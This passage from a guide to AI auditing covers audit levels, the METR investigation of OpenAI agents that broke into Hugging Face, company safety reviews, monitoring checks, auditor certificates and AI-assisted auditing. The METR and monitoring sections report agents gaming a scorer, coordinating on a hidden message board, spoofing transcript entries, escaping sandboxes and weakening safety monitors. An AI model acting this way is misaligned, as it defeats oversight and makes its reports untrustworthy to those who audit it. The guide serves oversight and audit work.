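At the higher levels, auditors would use compute accounting, which means checking the company's records of how it used its computing power against how much it had. If its chips could have done 100 units of work last month and the records cover only 92, the auditors would ask about the other eight. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model it didn't mention.

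AVERI recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it judged level 1 already achievable, and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods. It considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with the technology of the time. Auditors at level 1 take most of what the company tells them at face value, and AVERI concedes that some professions would not call this an audit.

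AVERI's proposal may be most useful in explaining how an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion about a company even when her findings about what she examined are correct. She might test the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs elsewhere. The company might loosen a filter the week after she tests it. Two parts of a system could be safe alone but dangerous together, for example when an agent splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Or the public product could be well protected while a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded research server and run it without any filters. AVERI proposes auditing the whole company and letting each conclusion expire when the facts behind it change.

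### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that left OpenAI's systems in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and limits of this work in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

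Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

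The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one started a message board in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Judging from their reasoning, the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

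The most worrying finding for auditors is that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one case, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back at once. METR found only small, obvious tests of this method and could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The false entries would still mislead a human auditor, so she should compare an agent's log with a record that the agent can't alter, such as one kept by separate network equipment.

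OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the message board but attacked nobody. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler rule. METR then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it had the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor can use this check when the audited company supplies the sample.

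OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover and chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, none of which covered whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR was free to describe these terms, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes this.

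The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. This model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had lied. An auditor in this position should use a different developer's model, if the company's secrecy rules allow it, and should read a random sample of transcripts herself.

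METR declined a fee but still faced some pressure, because it needs good relations with developers. It acknowledges that its judgement calls in drafting reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR conducted an incident investigation rather than an audit, because it did not judge OpenAI's controls against any criteria. The public has OpenAI's own account of why the safeguards failed, in a 37-page report published on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. That is better than no check, but readers can't tell from a company's report what its advisers asked to see or where they disagreed.

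### Safety cases and reviews at OpenAI

Since the break-in, OpenAI has described how it intends to control its models from training to release. The plan includes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

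OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the model. An in-house Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

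| Stage | What OpenAI mainly relies on | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring | Whether a halt order really stops a model within the promised 35 seconds |
| Use by staff | The model's own training, filters and monitoring | Whether the review was complete before the first employee got access |
| Public release | The same, plus investigations of suspicious use | Whether outside testers' results reached the decision-makers before the launch |

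The point when staff start using a model deserves the most attention. The model then leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk, but the public can't observe it, and there are no customers who could complain about problems.

The 35-second limit is specific enough to test. The auditor could order research jobs to be halted at random times and measure the delay. Because this control may have to stop an attack, she would probably accept a failure rate far below the 5% that the employer tolerated for skipped reviews, so she would need a much larger sample.

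The November document is OpenAI's description of its own controls. An auditor would use the commitments in it as criteria, but she would need other evidence to establish whether the reviews take place as described and whether a reviewer has ever said no. She would ask for the records of every review in the past year, including those that ended in a delay, and the name of whoever made each decision.

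Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Safeguards were outside the scope of METR's August investigation, so this would fill an important gap. The protocols cover scope, on-site access, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. An outsider should look first at the rules for resolving disputes over scope and publication, because they determine whether an unwelcome finding reaches the public.

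### Anthropic's reviews of its own models

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Automated monitors looked for cases where a model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. They found none in evaluations run in the company's own sandbox tooling, but they did find faulty sandbox settings that models had used. None of these led to a breach of outside systems. Anthropic has since added a filter that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

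Anthropic concluded that its models had acted wrongly in the cybersecurity incidents, but within a narrow scope. They kept to the exercises they had been given, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to conceal evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic published a wider review of unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Some of these took place on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

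These reviews show that Anthropic looks for problems and is willing to publish embarrassing ones. It also released a transcript from one incident, so outsiders can check part of the analysis. But the claim "never tried to conceal evidence" covers everything the company searched, and its value depends on how well the company searched. An auditor could test the monitors as she tested the recruiters, by planting invented transcripts of escapes and cover-ups among the real ones. She would also ask who chose the transcripts and whether anyone outside the evaluation team had read them.

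### Checking that the monitoring still runs

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A monitor produces no alerts when it has been switched off or when there is nothing to detect, so an auditor can't conclude from a lack of alerts that nothing went wrong.

She can tell the two apart by sending the monitor activity it should catch. Every hour, a harmless test program tries to reach a forbidden address, and she checks that an alert arrives and that a person responds. The tests have to look like ordinary agent activity, because an agent that can recognise them could let their alerts through and suppress the rest. She also checks that the monitor examines every agent run. If the computing cluster recorded 48,000 runs last week and the monitor examined 47,100, somebody has to explain the other 900.

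The auditor also lists every account that can change the monitor's settings, including those that agents use, and asks why each one needs that power. She keeps a copy of the approved settings where no agent can edit it, and compares it with the live version. Unlike in the audit of the ranking tool, she can't assume that the system she is auditing won't interfere with her evidence.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

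The best argument for compulsory audits is that developers now control the voluntary ones. OpenAI was forthcoming with METR, but it could set the dates, exclude questions and remove text, and it didn't have to invite anyone. Companies are less likely to invite auditors the more they have to hide. Airlines, by contrast, do not choose which weeks crash investigators may examine. The Decoder reports that METR has called for developers to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

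Developers can reasonably object that audits put their secrets at risk. An auditor with access to a model's weights or security plans gives thieves another way to get them, and one who works for several developers could pass ideas between them. To reduce these risks, auditors can work on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did, and AVERI suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. A leak is still possible, but developers already accept a similar risk with security testers and financial auditors.

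Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A level 2 audit priced at $1 million would be 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which California's main duties begin. Finding skilled people is harder than finding the money, because there are few experts in testing frontier models and developers compete to hire them. A law that required dozens of audits at once could lead to audits by people who don't understand what they are examining.

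The lack of criteria is harder to answer. If audits became compulsory now, auditors would mostly have to test developers against the developers' own frameworks. New York City's hiring law shows what can happen when the law requires audits before people agree on what a good audit is. But companies have little reason to agree on strict criteria while nobody applies them. AVERI also wants a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, using standards that the government approves.

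False reassurance could do the most damage. After three weeks of work, a level 1 auditor might report that she found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A minister or an insurer could easily read this as proof that the company is safe, although the auditor never looked at its internal models. Publishing the audit's level, exclusions and expiry date with every conclusion would help, but the HireVue case suggests that companies will leave such details out of their announcements unless a rule forbids it.

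Some developers favour more outside scrutiny. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Supporting standards for auditors is easier than accepting an audit whose scope someone else decides. A large developer may also gain from rules that match what it already does but would be expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

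These objections count most against a general verdict that a company is safe, which no auditor can yet support, and much less against two narrower duties. Lawmakers could require an independent investigation after every serious incident, with investigators who choose their own dates and questions. They could also require auditors to verify the factual claims in a developer's published framework, such as whether each review took place before staff got access to the model. Auditors already know how to verify such claims, and they can do it before anyone agrees on what level of safety is enough.

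## Skills, certificates and the auditor's own use of AI

Few people can do every part of an AI audit well. To audit the ranking tool, someone has to work out what a law requires, draw a random sample, get recruiters to talk frankly, judge a vendor's test results and write a finding that leads to action. An employer hiring an auditor needs to know which of these skills she has and where the others will come from.

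### Competence levels in the European profile

CEN's draft profile of the AI auditor sets levels for nine competences, on a scale from e-1 to e-5. Governance and quality management are at e-4. Risk, security, contracts, documentation, problem management and keeping up with technology are at e-3, which roughly means working independently. Testing is lowest, at e-2.

| Skill | Use in the audit of the ranking tool | Place in CEN's draft |
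|---|---|---|
| Audit method | Choosing a sample and judging whether the evidence is enough | Among the tasks, but not a competence of its own |
| Law | Working out what "competence" and "authority" require of the employer | A subject to be aware of, with no level |
| Statistics | Calculating what 9 failures in 60 say about the whole year | Not among the nine; the data scientist has data analysis at e-4 |
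| Machine learning | Judging whether the vendor's tests could have revealed a problem | Testing at e-2 |
| Interviewing | Learning why recruiters skip reviews | Communication skills, with no level |
| Writing | Stating a finding so that somebody has to act on it | Documentation at e-3 |

At level e-2, a person runs predefined tests, records the results and applies basic evaluation methods. The draft's education profile expects the auditor to recognise simple biases and flag them for further review, yet the auditor's tasks include testing systems for bias, accuracy and robustness. CEN puts the data scientist's testing at level e-4, which includes designing test frameworks and evaluating complex models for robustness and fairness.

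An auditor at e-2 could submit 300 CVs in two file formats and count how many applicants cross the interview cut-off. Someone else would have to decide whether 300 is enough, whether a limit of 2% makes sense and why the tool failed. The levels therefore suit a member of a team better than someone working alone. For the ranking tool, a lawyer might spend two days confirming the criteria, and a data scientist who had no part in choosing the tool might spend eight days designing the tests. The auditor would do most of the remaining work and write the conclusion.

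The auditor still needs to know enough to challenge the specialists. Before the data scientist runs a test, she can ask which result would count as a failure, and afterwards she can repeat one of the calculations. Otherwise she could sign a conclusion she can't defend to the board.

The draft has some oddities that CEN may have corrected in the final text. It describes the auditor's level e-4 in governance in the same words as the AI governance officer's level e-5. That description gives the auditor authority over the direction of AI governance, so she would no longer be independent. The assessments listed for her training in testing all concern documentation, so a college that followed them literally could pass an auditor who had never carried out a test.

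### What the main certificates test

ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) in May 2025 for existing auditors. According to ISACA's candidate guide, candidates have 150 minutes to answer 90 multiple-choice questions. AI operations account for 46% of the exam, governance and risk for 33%, and audit tools and techniques for 21%, or about 19 questions. The topics include sampling, collecting evidence and testing AI systems. Candidates may not bring a calculator. The certificate also includes no practical labs, according to an ISACA chart from April 2026, so a candidate can pass without ever having drawn a sample or tested a model.

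ISACA accepted only three qualifications for entry at the launch, but later announced a longer list in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. Under the current rules on ISACA's web page *How to get AAIA certified*, a candidate needs either an active CISA, ISACA's main certificate for IT auditors, or one of eight internal audit and accounting qualifications together with a role in IT audit or advice. The candidate guide and the April chart still list the original three, so the web page is the safer source for applicants. Holders must also complete 10 hours of AI training each year.

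Several training companies sell lead auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001. The courses typically last about a week and teach people to plan, lead and report on audits against the standard. Exams and entry rules vary by provider, so an employer should ask who set the exam and whether the candidate had to prove any audit experience.

Certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006, and passing such a course does not entitle anyone to issue them. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria to the certification market being new. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes requirements for both auditors and technical experts, which again suggests that the work needs more than one kind of person.

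The IAPP's AI governance certificate (AIGP) is the easiest to enter, because the *AIGP Candidate Handbook* sets no prerequisites. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* describes an exam of 2 hours 45 minutes, with 85 scored and 15 unscored questions. The exam covers how AI systems work, the laws and frameworks that apply to them, and how to govern them throughout their life. In February 2026 the IAPP added more on laws other than the EU's AI Act. The certificate suits someone who writes or interprets the rules, but its stated aims don't include gathering or judging audit evidence.

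| Certificate | Who can get it | What it mainly tests | What an employer still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAIA | Holders of an accepted audit or accounting qualification | Knowledge of AI risks, operations and audit techniques | Whether she can test a system and interpret the result |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Depends on the provider | Auditing a management system against the standard | Whether she can tell if the AI itself works |
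| IAPP's AIGP | Anyone | Knowledge of AI law and governance | Whether she has ever audited anything |

The organisations that sell these certificates say more about careers than about audit quality. In its guide, ISACA promises higher earning potential and cites unnamed "independent studies" of pay. The guide contains no evidence that certified auditors find more problems or make fewer mistakes.

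A researcher could test whether certified auditors do better work by giving certified and uncertified auditors with similar experience the same records, containing 20 known faults, and counting both the faults each group found and its false alarms. When hiring, an employer would learn more about an applicant's work from a similar test than from a certificate. It could give each applicant an invented log of 50 rejections and two hours to write one finding, then ask her what she can't conclude from the log.

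### Routes into the job

IT audit is the most direct route into AI auditing, because IT auditors already know how to test access rights, read logs and draw samples. They usually still have to learn how models fail and how to compare error rates between groups. In its chart, ISACA describes CISA as a mid-career certificate requiring five years' experience, so a graduate can't go straight to the AAIA. ISACA also recommends taking hands-on AI courses alongside the AAIA, which would help fill the gap in practical skills.

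Risk managers bring experience of judging likelihood and harm. ISACA has introduced a separate certificate for them, the AAIR, described in *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. Because of the 12-month rule, a risk manager who moves into internal audit has to leave her former systems to someone else at first, and in a small company those may be the systems that most need an audit.

Lawyers can turn a vague duty into a criterion and are used to questioning witnesses, but many have never calculated a confidence interval. Data scientists can test a model but may not be used to asking who supplied the data and whether that person had a reason to leave something out. They also can't get the AAIA without an audit or accounting qualification, so an employer that insists on that certificate could turn away the applicants who are best at testing.

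Reliable figures on AI auditing jobs are hard to find. CEN's draft lists AI auditor among the roles for which regulation has increased demand, but gives no vacancy numbers or salaries. Its estimate that Europe will need 20 million ICT professionals by 2030 covers the whole IT workforce. In a survey that ISACA cited when it launched the AAIA, 85% of professionals in fields such as audit and security said they would need more AI skills within two years to keep their job or advance. ISACA sells the training, and the survey measured what people expected, not what employers were hiring for. AI auditors are also hard to count because many have another job title. A job seeker would learn more from the tasks listed in current vacancies.

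### What happens when AI helps people look for failures

An AI assistant can do work that a small audit team has no time for. It can search 400 pages of vendor documents for every statement about testing, invent awkward CVs to test the ranking tool, or look for copied phrases in a year of recruiters' notes. The auditor can quickly check the passages it quotes, but can't easily tell what it missed.

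People can also get help from better tools and from each other. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by watching 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful biases in an AI image generator. One participant asked for pictures of an African man and his car, suspected a bias in how the generator showed people's possessions, and tried the same request with the scene set in the United States and in Africa. Participants found more to comment on when they tested places or occupations they knew, but most tested these only when told to.

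The resulting system, WeAudit, shows images from different requests side by side, encourages users to reflect on their own experience, and lets them discuss and verify one another's reports. In the main study, 45 users audited the image generator Stable Diffusion over three weeks, and 10 people who work on generative AI in industry then assessed WeAudit and the users' reports. Deng and colleagues found that WeAudit helped users notice harms they might have overlooked and write reports that developers could act on. They tested the system as a whole, so the study gives weaker evidence about which features helped.

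In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process with and without AI agents. In February 2026, 71 students at a US university tried to make a shopping assistant fail, for instance by getting it to recommend supplements in place of medicine. Most had never done such testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half had the agents first. One agent suggested attacks, another looked for failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. The students decided what to send, what counted as a failure and what to submit.

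| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that students rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The students found more failures with AI help, although 35 had no success either way and six did worse. Their own attacks also succeeded more often when they had the suggestions (12.9%, compared with 4.4% without AI help). They may have learned from the examples, but six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. The students had either all three agents or none, so the study can't separate the agents' effects.

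The students' judgement is more worrying. The second agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and in 264 of those (96%) the student recorded the same type of failure. But Park and colleagues counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 224 of the agent's reports were about attempts they did not count. Some of these reports may have described real failures of a kind the student wasn't aiming for, but students also complained that the agent reported too much. The higher severity ratings are therefore weak evidence that the students found more serious problems.

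They also submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing the agent's draft. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Students with 12 minutes and no career at stake have less reason to be careful than a professional auditor. But an auditor on a deadline could easily submit a draft unedited too, and a fluent 52-word draft gives her less reason to look again than writing the report herself would.

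Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. To act on a finding, these evaluators wanted to know what the students had tested, how the students had produced the result, and whether the attack could be repeated after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the helper agents. An audit team would therefore need to record unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones.

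### Checking the assistant's work

Suppose the auditor gives an AI assistant the records of all 27,000 rejections and asks it to flag those with no sign of a real review. It flags 3,500. She then reads a random sample of the records it flagged and another of those it passed:

| Records | Number | Sample she reads | No real review in the sample | Estimate for all such records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
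| Flagged | 3,500 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 2,800 |
| Not flagged | 23,500 | 200 | 6 (3%) | 705 |
| Total | 27,000 | 300 | | 3,505 |

If she had checked only the flagged records, she would have missed about a fifth of the problem. The estimate for the records that the assistant passed is also the less certain of the two relative to its size, with a 95% interval of about 260 to 1,500. Even so, the assistant has given HR a list of 3,500 specific rejections to look into, which her sample of 60 could not have provided.

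**Shared blind spots.** In the study by Park and colleagues, the helper agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. If such a model lacks the information that a supplement is dangerous with a certain medicine, the shopping assistant may recommend it and the helper may fail to flag the error. A model from another developer may make the same mistake because it was trained on similar data. The random sample that the auditor reads herself should therefore include conversations that no model flagged. She should also test whether hidden text in a CV or a vendor's document can change what her AI assistant reports.

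**Confidentiality.** Audit files contain applicants' CVs, complaints and descriptions of security weaknesses. An auditor would report a recruiter for pasting such material into a public chatbot, and the same rule applies to her. She needs an AI tool that the employer has approved, under a contract that stops the provider from training on the files and limits how long it keeps them. She can also remove names wherever the test doesn't depend on them. The tool then belongs in the employer's inventory as its 41st AI system, and someone outside the audit team should audit it.

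The chief audit executive approves the report and answers for it, even if an AI assistant wrote the whole draft. The working papers should therefore record the model and version, the instructions it received, what it produced and what a person checked, so that a second auditor can repeat the work. As in the recruiters' new review, the auditor can also write down her own provisional conclusion and severity rating before she opens the draft. If she then changes her mind, she records the evidence that persuaded her.
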